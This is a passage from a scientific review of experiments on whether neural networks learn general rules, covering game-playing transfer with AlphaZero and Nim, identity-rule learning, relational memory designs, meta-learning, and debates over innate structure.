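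All these win rates were measured with the search. Gao and colleagues tested the network without it only on how well it predicted the moves in recorded games. After training on 9-by-9 games, the network predicted moves on the 13-by-13 board reasonably well, but much worse than the network trained on 13-by-13 games.

Training on the small board also sped up later training on the larger one. Starting from the 9-by-9 weights, the network needed ten passes through the 13-by-13 games to reach a win rate of 72.4%, compared with more than 40 when it started from random weights.

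### From small boards to much larger ones

Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Train on Small, Play the Large*, tried bigger jumps in board size. Their program, ScalableAlphaZero, treats the board as a graph. Each square is a node linked to the squares beside, above and below it, and one extra node is linked to all the others so that information can cross the board quickly. The network uses the same weights at every node. It also evaluates randomly chosen parts of the board and combines the resulting move probabilities with those for the whole board.

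ScalableAlphaZero learned Othello by self-play for three days on boards from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8, and Gomoku for two and a half days on boards up to 9 by 9. In tests it used 100 simulations a move. One opponent was a "greedy" program that picks its moves by a hand-written formula. Against that program, ScalableAlphaZero scored 85% at Othello on a 16-by-16 board and 80% at Gomoku on a 17-by-17 board, counting a draw as half a win.

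The same design scored only 32% and 34% after training for three days on those large boards themselves. Games on a small board are shorter and their positions simpler, so with the same amount of computing, training on small boards led to better play on large boards than training on the large boards did. People who start Go on a small board presumably benefit in the same way.

Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv also played their program against an AlphaZero that had trained on the test board for about ten times as long. Their program scored 54% at Othello on a 16-by-16 board, 84% on a 20-by-20 board, and 100% at Gomoku on both 17-by-17 and 19-by-19 boards. These scores measure only relative strength. This AlphaZero had a shallower network and far less computing power than DeepMind's, and Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv say that its 19-by-19 Gomoku version played poorly against every opponent.

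The program's transfer to the larger board depended on evaluating both the whole board and random parts of it. Without the evaluations of random parts, its score against AlphaZero on the 16-by-16 Othello board fell from 54% to 41%. When the program used only those evaluations, its score fell to 5%. Copying local patterns from small boards was not enough for Othello, where one move can flip a line of pieces right across the board.

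### From one game to another

In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) changed the size and shape of the board, the types of piece and the conditions for winning. In some tests, they moved a network to a different game. They note that Marcus had listed many of these changes as challenges for learning in games.

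The researchers used Ludii, a collection of more than 500 games that share one format for describing positions. The input to the network is a stack of planes, each recording one kind of fact, such as where player 1's pieces stand. To move a network from Hex to Go, for example, the program pairs the plane for player 1's stones in one game with the matching plane in the other and copies the weights across. In a zero-shot test, any plane without a match gets weights of 0. If the games have different types of piece, the program matches pieces with identical names or, if there are none, those with the most similar written rules.

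Soemers and colleagues report a variety of successful zero-shot transfers, but the network does only part of what Gentner describes in human analogy. People designed the procedure that pairs the objects, and the network applies whatever it has learned about the relations between them.

### Moving one block

Networks can also struggle when the board stays the same size but its layout changes. In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. *Schema Networks* (2017) reports how A3C, a method that trains a network to choose actions from experience, performed on altered versions of the game. A3C practised for 200,000 frames on standard Breakout only, then struggled when the researchers changed the layout, for example by adding a wall in the middle. The researchers averaged only the best two of its five training runs, which gave it some advantage.

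The researchers' own system learned what happens when objects collide, then planned its moves by working out their consequences. After training for 100,000 frames on a smaller version of the game, it beat A3C in every variation. A ball bounces the same way after a wall is added, but a habit of moving the paddle in a certain way may stop working. But A3C practised on only one layout, so this experiment can't show whether more varied practice would have helped.

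Tan and Motani (2022), in *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, tested this with a version of AlphaZero. Two players take turns on a 7-by-7 grid with one blocked square that neither can use. The first to get four in a row wins, and if the grid fills up, the second player wins. With correct play, the first player can win wherever the block is.

AlphaZero trained for two weeks with the block in the central square, D4. It then moved first in games against a program that looks two moves ahead and scores positions with a formula written by the researchers. With the block still in the centre, AlphaZero won all 100 games, even when it used its policy without search. When the block was moved one square diagonally, to E5, it lost all 100, even with 1,000 simulations a move. Such lopsided scores suggest that the programs were repeating much the same game, so each set of 100 games is weaker evidence than 100 independent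 results would be.

Tan and Motani show that a winning sequence of moves for the central block also wins with the block at E5, so the new position was no harder. But in training, no one had placed a piece on the central square, so the network had no examples of what a piece there was worth. Marcus's copying network had a similar gap in its training, where the last input was always 0.

On the altered board, AlphaZero did worse than a plain tree search with no network. The plain search, which judges positions by playing random moves to the end of the game, won nine games out of 100 against the same opponent with the same 1,000 simulations a move, and 51 with 10,000. AlphaZero's policy and value estimates had apparently steered its search away from good moves.

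Tan and Motani then trained further versions in which the block's position varied between games, and tested each with the block in all 49 positions. The table gives the share of 490 games that AlphaZero won as first player:

| Block positions in training | 100 simulations a move | 1,000 simulations a move |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| D3 and D4 | 62.4% | 84.7% |
| C3, D3 and D4 | 90.4% | 98.6% |

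Both remedies worked. More search raised the first win rate from 28.4% to 74.3% without changing the network's weights, so the gain did not come from better learning. Training on three block positions instead of one raised it to 90.4% with the original amount of search. As with the same-or-different networks, the rule extended further when the training examples were more varied.

### The rule of Nim

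Mathematicians have solved Nim completely, whereas in most chess or Go positions no one knows for certain which move is best. Players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find out who is winning, write the size of each heap in binary and count the 1s in each column. A column with an even number of 1s gives 0, and one with an odd number gives 1. The result is the *nim-sum*, which amounts to adding the heaps in binary without carrying. If it is zero, the player to move loses against correct play. Take heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3:

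| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every column is even, so the player to move is losing. Any move changes one heap and so makes at least one column odd. The opponent can always reply by making every column even again. Since an empty board also has a nim-sum of zero, the opponent will take the last counter.

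With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the ones column has five 1s, the twos and fours columns have two each, and the eights column has one. The nim-sum is 1001 in binary, which is nine. To win, a player has to change the eights and ones columns and leave the others alone. Only the heap of nine has a 1 in the eights column, so the only winning move is to take that whole heap.

Each digit of the nim-sum is a parity, which is hard to learn from partial patterns. If every heap holds one counter or none, the player to move wins when the number of counters is odd. If one heap is covered, a player who sees all the others still can't tell whether the number is odd or even. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, contrast this with chess and Go, where a player who can see most of the board usually has some idea of who is ahead.

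They apply the point to Nim in general, which goes too far. If the heap of one is covered in the position 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, the visible heaps have a nim-sum of eight, so the player to move is winning whether or not there is a counter under the cover. But the winning move depends on what is covered. The player must take eight counters from the heap of nine if the covered heap is empty, and all nine if it isn't. With larger heaps, it can therefore be hard to find the winning move even when it is easy to judge that the position is winning.

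### Training AlphaZero on Nim

Zhou and Riis wrote their own version of AlphaZero and trained it on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, always starting from heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. The network was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network designed to retain information over long sequences. It processed the board as a row of numbers, with 1 for a counter, 0 for a missing counter and −1 between heaps. The search used 50 simulations per move with five heaps, 60 with six and 100 with seven.

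Each network trained and played only on its own board size, so the study tests whether self-play leads a network to the rule of Nim, but not whether a rule learned on a small board carries over to a large one.

Zhou and Riis measured progress in two ways. A rating, like those of chess players, came from matches against all the network's earlier versions. They also compared the policy and value with the correct answers, using every position on five heaps and 10,000 random positions on the larger boards:

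| Heaps | Possible positions | Rating during training | Accuracy of the value | Accuracy from always answering "winning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | Rose quickly | Reached 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Rose slowly | Above 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | Largely flat after about 420 iterations | Near 50% | 93.6% |

The last column follows from the rule and changes how the accuracy figures should be read. Zhou and Riis compare them with the 50% that a coin toss would score, but most positions in Nim are winning for the player to move. On five heaps, whatever the first four contain, exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the fifth makes the nim-sum zero, so a program that called every position winning would be right 90% of the time. The network's 90% is therefore no evidence that it learned the nim-sum, and on six and seven heaps it does far worse than such a program would.

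The policy is a better test, since always choosing the same move would usually be wrong. On five heaps, the policy ranked a winning move first much more often than random choice would. On seven heaps, it was hardly better than random.

In the opening position, the five-heap network gave the only winning move a probability of 97.9%. Zhou and Riis then tested heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, which differ from the opening by two counters. The winning move is to take seven from the heap of nine, but the network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight, which loses.

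The search didn't correct this. It had tried the winning move about once after 65,536 simulations and about nine times after nearly 4.2 million. The network correctly rated the position after taking eight as bad, but the search never explored the right alternative enough to prefer it. On a six-heap position where the policy favoured wrong moves less strongly, the search found the winning move and, after 4.2 million simulations, had given it 99.1% of its attempts.

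On seven heaps, the network gave little guidance for the first move, since its policy was nearly uniform over the 49 legal moves and its values were close to zero. Three moves win: taking three from the heap of nine, seven from the heap of 11 or 11 from the heap of 13. (Zhou and Riis mistakenly list the first as taking seven.) After 4.2 million simulations, the search had given the other two winning moves 1.15% and 0.65% of its attempts, less than the 2% each would have received from an equal split.

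### Is parity to blame?

Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments on five heaps to find the cause. In one, they replaced the network with a table that stored a separate policy and value for every position, and left the rest of the training unchanged. The table's policy reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's. Self-play had therefore provided enough information to do much better on this small board, but the network did not learn to use it. A table can't generalise at all, however, and this one succeeded because the program could visit most of the 3,840 positions, which would be infeasible on a large board.

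In the other experiment, Zhou and Riis gave each player their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, to avoid running out of moves first. The network learned this within ten training iterations. They take the contrast as evidence that parity is the obstacle. This evidence is weak, because taking one counter is right in every position, and almost any other rule would be harder to learn.

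Schwarzschild and colleagues' recurrent networks learned to compute parity even for strings longer than those in training, but they were given the correct answer for every digit of every training string. A Nim network is given only the result of the whole game, and early in training that result is unreliable because players often lose from winning positions. Zhou and Riis report from earlier work that even a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network guessing at parity.

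A network can represent the rule of Nim, even though networks trained by self-play failed to learn it in the cases that Zhou and Riis tested. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a way to write a game's rule directly into a network's weights, without training. For Nim with three piles of up to seven counters, the resulting network never loses from any of the 448 winning positions.

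They don't claim that it always would. They tried only one type of network, which had to learn for itself that the order of the heaps doesn't matter, and they didn't test later improvements to AlphaZero's search. Although they describe human mastery of Nim as a single abstract insight, they tested no people. The mathematician Charles Bouton published the solution in 1901, and a player who has read it doesn't have to discover it, as the network did.

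### Champions with blind spots

Winning from the usual starting position doesn't require a general rule. Zhou and Riis call a player who can do this a *champion*, and one who finds the best move in every position an *expert*. Their example is a game with one heap of two counters and, say, 100 heaps of one. The only winning opening is to take both counters from the heap of two. A network can memorise that move, and it then has no real choices left because every remaining heap has one counter. To play well from other positions in the same game, it would have to tell whether the number of heaps of one was odd or even.

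Strong chess programs also have gaps of this kind. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, on a chess position constructed to work like a small game of Nim. Its policy gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%. Search corrected this almost immediately. But in a position from one of its games against the program Stockfish, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining more than a million positions.

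Go programs have blind spots too. Zhou and Riis cite attacks that exploit them in KataGo, a superhuman program. In some of these attacks, researchers altered a position without changing the best move, and KataGo then played a worse move.

The journal *Machine Learning* published the Nim study in 2026. Riis concludes in *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (Queen Mary University of London, 2026) that "impressive performance alone is not proof that a system has learned the underlying principle". The university adds that the findings don't diminish what self-play has achieved in chess and Go.

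### Showing the previous position

Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, looked for a way to make Nim easier to learn. He proved that a restricted kind of network, with a fixed number of layers and weights from a fixed, limited range, cannot play perfectly on boards of every size from the current position alone, because it can't compute the parity of arbitrarily long inputs. The proof doesn't cover ordinary networks or explain why they fail in training, but it suggested a remedy.

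Riis proposed giving the network the previous position as well as the current one. The current heaps are enough to determine the best move in Nim, but knowing the previous position can make that move much easier to find. Suppose a player leaves heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3, which have a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent reduces the heap of two to one. In binary, that heap has gone from 10 to 01, so the twos and ones columns have both changed. The player has to change the same two columns back using a single heap. The heap of three is 11 in binary, so removing it restores the nim-sum to zero.

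This calculation involves only the heap that changed and one heap that can cancel the change, so the player never has to count the 1s across the whole board. Riis calls the method *restoration*, and he tested whether networks could learn it on boards with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, using a million training examples. A network that received only the current position rarely restored the zero nim-sum, while one that also received the previous position learned to do so. A graph on *NIM*, Queen Mary University of London's demonstration page for this work, shows the network with only the current position staying near chance.

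The local rule works only when the previous position had a nim-sum of zero. A player who is already winning and makes no mistakes always meets this condition, but the rule can't be used to reach such a position from an arbitrary start. Riis also trained his networks on correct moves he had calculated in advance. He leaves to later work the question of whether a network could discover restoration by playing against itself.

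## Experiments that change the network's starting point

Riis made Nim easier to learn by giving his network an extra input. Other researchers keep the task the same and change the network before training begins. Their experiments are the most direct test of the long-standing explanation, which is that networks fail because of the combination of back-propagation and an unstructured starting point. If a network still trained by back-propagation extends the rule to new cases when given a different starting point, then the original starting point was the obstacle. If it still fails, either the researchers chose the wrong starting point or the failure has another cause.

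Designers can build components into the network, such as units that compare two inputs, or train it on something else first so that it starts with useful weights. Success may then mean less than it seems, because a network with a built-in equality check will naturally do well on a test of equality. The more important result is what else the built-in component helps the network learn.

### Units that compare two letters

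In *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks*, Weyde and Kopparti (2018) used the ABA and ABB patterns from the infant study. They trained a multilayer perceptron and three kinds of recurrent network on three-letter strings from a 12-letter alphabet, keeping half the letters out of training. Every network classified its training strings perfectly. On strings of new letters, all four were at chance in telling ABA from ABB, and the best score on any classification task was 55%, against 50% for guessing. When the recurrent networks had to predict the third letter, they got 0% right. Random guessing would have got about 8% right, but the networks mostly predicted letters from their training set.

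The code was one-hot, so Marcus's training independence predicts this failure. To test whether training independence fully explained it, Weyde and Kopparti included every letter in training and held out only particular strings. For example, if "ded" was a test string, "ede" could be a training string. Accuracy was still 50%. The units for "d" had been active in training, but nothing in the network's design indicated that the "d" unit in first position and the "d" unit in third represented the same letter.

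They then added units that supply this link. Each computes

f(x, y) = |x − y|

for the two inputs that stand for the same letter in two positions. Further units add up these differences for each pair of positions. With a three-letter alphabet, "a" is 1 0 0 and "b" is 0 1 0. Comparing "a" with "b" gives differences of 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 2. Comparing any letter with itself gives 0, even if the letter never occurred in training. Training leaves the weights into these units alone and adjusts the others by back-propagation as before.

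The table gives accuracy on new letters when the task was to tell ABA from ABB:

| Added to the network | Multilayer perceptron | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Separate differences, as extra inputs | 50% | 65% |
| One sum for each pair of positions, as extra inputs | 75% | 75% |
| The same sums, placed in the hidden layer | 100% | 100% |

The network's starting point was clearly an obstacle, since back-propagation found a general solution once the right comparisons were in place. But moving the same sums from the input to the hidden layer raised accuracy from 75% to 100%, and Weyde and Kopparti can only guess why. Training may not use the relevant information properly even when the network has it from the start.

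When the task was to predict the third letter, the LSTM reached at most 22% accuracy with the comparison units alone, and the other recurrent networks stayed at 0%. All of them reached 100% when Weyde and Kopparti added a component that estimates which earlier letter will come next and raises that letter's probability. This design built in both the comparison and a way to turn its result into a letter prediction, so the networks only had to learn which of the two earlier letters to repeat.

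On other tasks, the effect of the units depended on where Weyde and Kopparti put them. As extra inputs, they made networks worse at predicting the next character in English text. In the hidden layer they did no harm, and networks that had them there also learned classes that combined a pattern with a particular first letter. The full version, with the added part for prediction, did better than plain networks on both English text and folk melodies. However, the units are useful only within narrow limits. Kopparti and Weyde (2019), in *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks*, tested them on pairs of binary strings. With the units in the hidden layer, the network judged whether two strings were equal with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 58% at judging whether one string was the reverse of the other and 62% on parity, compared with 50% and 51% for a plain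 network. Reversal also involves matching digits, but it pairs the first digit with the last, while the units compare digits in the same position. The designers had built in the comparisons needed to test equality, and a different pairing of digits would need different connections.

### A memory that keeps items apart from the rule

The units above are set up in advance to compare particular inputs. *Emergent Symbols Through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) builds in a more general mechanism, which attaches any item to a label that stands for it. The paper's Emergent Symbol Binding Network has an *encoder*, which turns each image into a list of 128 numbers, and a *controller*, a recurrent network that works out the answer but never receives those numbers. A memory with two columns connects them. One holds the encoder's lists, and the other holds *keys*, lists of numbers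 that the controller produces.

For each image, the network goes through these steps:

1. The controller produces a new key, before it has any information about the current image.
2. The encoder turns the image into its list of numbers.
3. The network compares this list with every list already in memory.
4. It retrieves the keys stored beside the earlier lists, giving most weight to the closest matches, along with a confidence value that reflects how close they were.
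5. It stores the new list and the new key side by side.
6. The controller receives the retrieved key and the confidence value, and uses them in the next step.

Suppose the network must say whether two characters are the same, and both are K. It stores the code for the first K beside a key that amounts to "first item". The second K matches that code closely, so the controller receives "first item" with high confidence and can answer "same". If the second character is R, memory still holds only one entry, so the controller again receives "first item", but with low confidence. It can learn to answer from the confidence value alone, which depends on whether the characters match, whatever they are. When Webb and colleagues removed the confidence values, accuracy on this task fell to 50%, as one would expect.

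People designed the two columns, but the network learns the keys through back-propagation, which is why its symbols are called "emergent". The researchers found that a trained network wrote nearly the same keys for the first three items of a problem whether the characters were familiar or new.

They used 100 characters from the world's writing systems and four tasks:

- In *same or different*, the network compares two characters.
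- In *relational match-to-sample*, it receives a source pair and two target pairs and must choose the target with the same relation. If the source is two identical characters, the answer is the pair of identical characters.
- In *distribution of three*, two rows contain the same three characters in any order, and it must choose the missing one from four options.
- In *identity rules*, it must work out whether the first row follows ABA, ABB or AAA, then complete the second row in the same way.

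In one of the hardest versions, only five characters appeared in training and the test used the other 95:

| Task | Training problems | Guessing | Binding network | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 40 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 69.4% |
| Relational match-to-sample | 480 | 50% | 95.0% | 79.8% | 60.7% |
| Distribution of three | 360 | 25% | 99.7% | 32.1% | 34.8% |
| Identity rules | 8,640 | 25% | 99.2% | 67.1% | 62.5% |

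In the same-or-different task, Webb and colleagues reduced the training set to as few as two characters, which allow only four problems. The binding network still scored 100%, compared with 72.3% for the transformer.

These figures understate what ordinary networks can do. When 50 characters appeared in training, the transformer scored at least 95% on the other 50 in every task, and the LSTM nearly did. The built-in memory therefore mostly reduced the variety of examples that a network needed. This matters because people need so few, but the transformer's and LSTM's scores contradict the idea that a network without built-in memory can learn only about the items it has seen in training.

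The memory also relied on a rescaling step. Before the comparison, all the networks in the table rescaled each image's numbers relative to the other images in the same problem. Without this step, and with 95 characters held back, the binding network fell to chance on the first two tasks and to 62.0% on distribution of three, though it still scored 95.2% on identity rules. It failed on same or different even with familiar characters, so its difficulty there was in learning the task at all. Webb and colleagues note that longer training or other settings might have helped.

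*A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (Sinha, Webb and Cohen, 2020) describes an earlier version of the model in which the encoder could have done the generalising, because it was trained on all the items, including those that were withheld from the rule task. In the later study, Webb and colleagues trained the encoder only on the permitted characters. They also replaced it with an untrained random encoder, and the binding network still scored at least 93.8% on every task.

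The drawback of this design is that the controller receives information about which earlier items resemble the current one and how closely, but nothing about what the items are. It would struggle to learn, for example, that each shape in a row is darker than the last. Webb and colleagues ask whether separating the controller so strictly from the content of the items limits the rules a network can learn. Their images also each contained a single character, already separated from everything else.

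Later work turned the principle into a family of designs. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2024) call it *the relational bottleneck*, meaning that later layers receive comparisons between items and not the items themselves. Kerg, Mittal and colleagues (2022) showed that a simple design can do this. They removed the memory, compared every item with every other, and passed only the resulting table of similarities to an ordinary network, which generalised well on tasks of this kind. A transformer also compares items, but it passes on their content too, so it can still learn a shortcut based on content, which a bottleneck prevents. The bottleneck helps with rules about sameness in general, not just those in one test, but it doesn't help where the content matters.

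### From Breakout to Pong

*A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization* (Doumas, Puebla and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that learned Breakout and could then play Pong on first exposure, even though the paddle moves from side to side in Breakout and up and down in Pong. The model represents a situation by relations between objects, such as the ball being further to the right than the paddle, and binds each object to its role by the timing of its units' activity. To play Pong, it uses an analogy that matches "further right" in Breakout to "higher up" in Pong, and matches the useful moves in the same way.

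This approach is much closer to Gentner's structure-mapping than the game transfers of Soemers and colleagues, where people designed the procedure for pairing the parts of two games. The model finds the correspondence itself, and it learns its relations from examples instead of being given them.

The model is indirect evidence about back-propagation, though, because it learns relations by a different method and has a built-in procedure for drawing analogies. It shows that a network-like system with enough structure can make the transfer that Marcus asked for, but not that back-propagation could do the same from a different starting point. The model also receives the screen already divided into objects, and many image networks have difficulty making that division.

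### Learning a better code first

A less drastic remedy is to keep the architecture but change how the input represents each object. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, agree with Marcus that a one-hot code prevents networks from extending equality to new objects, but they deny that solving this requires built-in operations over variables.

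In one set of experiments, a list of random numbers represented each object, so practically every object activated every input unit. Some versions first pre-trained these lists by training a network to report up to ten yes-or-no properties of each object, none related to equality, while back-propagation adjusted both the lists and the weights. A multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer then learned to judge whether two objects were the same. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on new objects after more than 1,000 examples, and it learned faster with pre-trained lists.

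Geiger and colleagues also worked out weights that solve the task exactly. One hidden unit computes a − b, another computes b − a, and each replaces a negative result with 0. The sum of their outputs is |a − b|, which is what Weyde and Kopparti's comparison unit calculates. An ordinary network can therefore contain that unit without a designer adding it, and training can find weights that perform much the same function.

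One likely reason Geiger and colleagues' networks succeeded with random codes, when Tupper and Shahriari's failed, is that their training was more varied. Tupper and Shahriari trained on 24 letters, while Geiger and colleagues supplied a stream of new pairs and never repeated one. With that much variety, the test objects may not have been outside the training space. Sinha and colleagues make this objection to another study, whose objects were random lists of 50 numbers. They argue that with enough of these lists in training, a new object may be close to a familiar one, so the network only has to interpolate. The objection applies more strongly to Geiger and colleagues, who used lists of ten numbers here and of only two in an experiment on ABA sequences.

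Variety can't be the only difference, either. Kopparti and Weyde trained plain networks on thousands of pairs of binary strings, and the networks still performed at chance, even when every test string had appeared in training as part of an unequal pair. Their networks were generally smaller than those of Geiger and colleagues, and their codes used only 0 and 1. Geiger and colleagues also reported the best result from a wide search of settings. No experiment here shows which of these differences mattered.

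Geiger and colleagues then tried a harder task, equality between relations. Given two pairs of objects, the network had to answer "yes" if both pairs matched or neither did. A network with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000 examples. They then used a network that had learned only simple equality three times, once on each pair and once on the two results. It did better than chance with no training on the new task, and within 2,000 examples it was nearly perfect. The network reused what it had learned, but Geiger and colleagues joined the parts by hand, as they acknowledge. It therefore did not have to learn that the task calls for three equality judgements in that order, which is a large part of the rule.

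Other pretrained weights speed up learning but don't let a network handle new cases immediately. Huang, Huebner and Willits (2022), in *Generalization and Transfer Learning in Neural Networks*, trained small networks to name the shape, size and colour of a figure on an 8-by-8 grid, but placed the figures in only the top half or only the bottom half. The networks scored at chance in the other half, because the weights from those squares had never changed. After further training on the whole grid, some of them named the shapes perfectly within 100,000 examples, while networks that started from random weights needed at least 600,000.

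Huang and colleagues conclude that the trained networks had learned what a shape is and lacked only a way to connect new inputs to that knowledge. The reduction in training examples supports this conclusion, although a person who can recognise a domino at the top of a screen needs no further examples to recognise it at the bottom. Convolutional layers supply the missing connection for position, and the memory in Webb and colleagues' network supplies it for new characters.

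### Practice at learning new words

Meta-learning aims to improve a network's ability to learn rules by making it learn a new one in every training episode. Lake and Baroni, whose SCAN test had shown networks failing on new verbs, applied this idea in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Nature, 2023). Their network was a standard transformer that started from random weights.

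For each training episode, a program generated a new miniature language from a random grammar. The study examples might show that "dax" means a red circle, "zup" means a yellow circle and "dax fep" means three red circles. The network might then be asked what "zup fep" means, and the correct answer would be three yellow circles. The network received the examples and the question together, and back-propagation adjusted its weights according to its answer. The words could mean something else in the next episode, so memorising them was useless. After training, the weights stayed fixed, and the network had to work out the meanings of new words from the examples in its input.

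Lake and Baroni gave one such language to 25 people, with 14 study examples. About 81% of the people's answers matched the grammar exactly, compared with about 82% of the network's. The network also made similar mistakes, such as giving one circle for each word. This resemblance is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had deliberately included human-like mistakes in the training answers.

When the training episodes shuffled the meanings of SCAN's words, the same method reduced errors on the new-verb test to below 1%. But the network got everything wrong on SCAN's test of longer outputs, and on the new and more complex sentence structures in another test, COGS. The episodes had given it practice at using new words in familiar kinds of sentence, but not at producing longer outputs or handling new structures. Lake and Baroni accept that their method does not automatically produce forms of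 generalisation that a network hasn't practised.

The network learned more than the answer to one test, since it could learn words that were new to it in languages that were also new to it, but it did not gain a general ability to extend rules. Gupta and colleagues reported a similar result in 2025. They used meta-learning to teach small convolutional networks to judge sameness, and practice on many kinds of shape carried over to other kinds.

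In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) used meta-learning to choose a network's starting weights. They defined a probability distribution over simple artificial languages that made some patterns more likely than others, then trained the network on many languages drawn from it until its weights were a good starting point for learning another. From these weights, it learned new artificial languages from a few examples, and it could also learn aspects of English grammar from ordinary sentences. The network begins with a strong preference among rules but has no special units for variables. The experiment therefore separates having a bias towards rules from having parts designed to carry them out, which the debate often treats together.

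### How much should come first?

*Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) treats any mind or machine as the product of four things: its built-in algorithms, representational formats and knowledge, and its experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, as starting "tabula rasa". Marcus replies that its programmers gave it tree search, convolutional layers, the layout of the board and the rules of the game. They also had it exploit the symmetry of Go under rotation and reflection, but left this out of the chess version of AlphaZero because chess lacks that symmetry.

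Marcus's list of what was built in is correct. He also claims that this added structure explains part of the success, which is plausible but rests on a comparison nobody had published. DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had no tree search and no built-in rules, and Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried it on Go without success and did not report this. Later work showed that one item on his list could be learned instead. DeepMind's MuZero (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) learned its own model of each game for the search to use and matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although the tree search was still built in.

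Marcus proposes ten candidates for machinery to build into more general systems, including operations over variables, representations of objects, causality, and the distinction between a kind of thing and an individual example of it. He reports that the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun said in a 2017 debate that none of the ten needs to be innate. Marcus points out that LeCun had argued in an early paper on convolution that generalisation improves as designers build in more knowledge.

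The usual reply to Marcus is that evolution was a long period of training, which engineers can replace with pre-training. Geiger and colleagues suggest something similar by describing living creatures as "pretrained" by their experience and their evolved perceptual systems. Marcus considers the usual reply one of the weakest he has heard. He argues that if evolution counts as learning, the word covers everything on both sides of the dispute. In his view, evolution produces machinery with prior knowledge, "not an alternative to prior knowledge." His argument clarifies how to use the word "learning," but leaves open whether engineers have to design such machinery or can get it from training.

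His evidence that people are born with it is also uneven. He cites the infant rule-learning experiments, which the large replications have since undermined. Other evidence he cites doesn't depend on those experiments, such as the finding that a newborn brain keeps its basic structure even when its cells have been unable to signal to one another.

If Marcus is right, a network without dedicated machinery for variables should keep failing on cases just beyond its training, and broader training should move those failures further out without eliminating them. Lake and Baroni's results on longer outputs fit that prediction. It would count against him if a general-purpose network learned a new kind of rule from a few examples and extended it as far as people do, after earlier training that included no practice in that kind of extension. Ordinary networks that generalise after training on 50 characters,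 or on thousands of random objects, already weigh against the strongest version of his claim, but not against the claim that people need far fewer examples.

Those who favour learned starting points should expect training on more varied episodes to improve even kinds of generalisation that the episodes do not include. If the network improved only on the kinds it had practised, that would be strong evidence against their view. A fair test would therefore withhold a whole kind of generalisation from training, such as extending a rule to longer sequences, and not just a set of words.

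Such a test would still have to control where the practice came from. Lake and Baroni generated their episodes from grammars that contain variables, and McCoy and Griffiths specified a preference for certain languages in advance. In both cases people supplied the structure through the training data instead of the wiring, so each side can cite the results as support. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that pre-training on human text raises the same difficulty on a far larger scale. Researchers who build parts by hand would need to test whether those parts help with rules their designers didn't have in mind. Marcus acknowledges that he knows of no systematic search for the kinds of innate knowledge that would help across a broad range of problems.

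## What is found inside trained networks

Lake and Baroni's meta-learning network matched people's accuracy on invented words, but different calculations can produce the same answers, so accuracy alone can't show how the network reached them. Researchers therefore also examine a network's *internal activity*, the numbers its hidden units produce as it processes an input.

Researchers can read information out of the activity inside a network. For example, they record this activity for many inputs and check whether they can use a simple formula to work out from it if two items were the same, or whether inputs that follow the same rule produce similar activity. A positive result shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A network trained to name colours might also contain information about shape that has no effect on its answers.

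Researchers can also alter the activity and see whether the output changes. They switch units off (*ablation*) or replace the units' activity with activity recorded from another input (*activation patching*). If some units carry the rule ABB, copying their activity into a network processing an ABA sequence should make it continue the sequence as ABB. A change in output is much better evidence that the network uses the information, though only on the inputs the researchers tried.

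### A perfect score without the object

*Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning* (Dimitriadis and Samothrakis, 2025) uses a task simple enough that it is clear what a network should have learned. Each picture contains one coloured shape on a black background. The network receives the picture and a signal meaning "left" or "up", and must draw the shape six pixels further in that direction. An answer counts as correct only if every pixel is right.

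In training, red squares moved left or up, while blue squares and red crosses moved only up. The training data therefore included both shapes, both colours and both directions. An intermediate test used blue crosses moving up, and blue squares and red crosses moving left. The hardest test used blue crosses moving left.

A multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network and a transformer all did well on new pictures of the kinds they were trained on, but none drew a correct picture of a blue cross moving left. On the intermediate test, the transformer got about 40% right and the other two no more than 10%. In most of its errors on that test, the convolutional network drew the right object in the wrong place, because it moved each kind of object only as that kind had moved in training. A fourth network, designed to separate a scene into objects, got 1.3% right on the intermediate test. But it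 got only 74% right even on the kinds it was trained on, so its low score is weaker evidence about generalisation.

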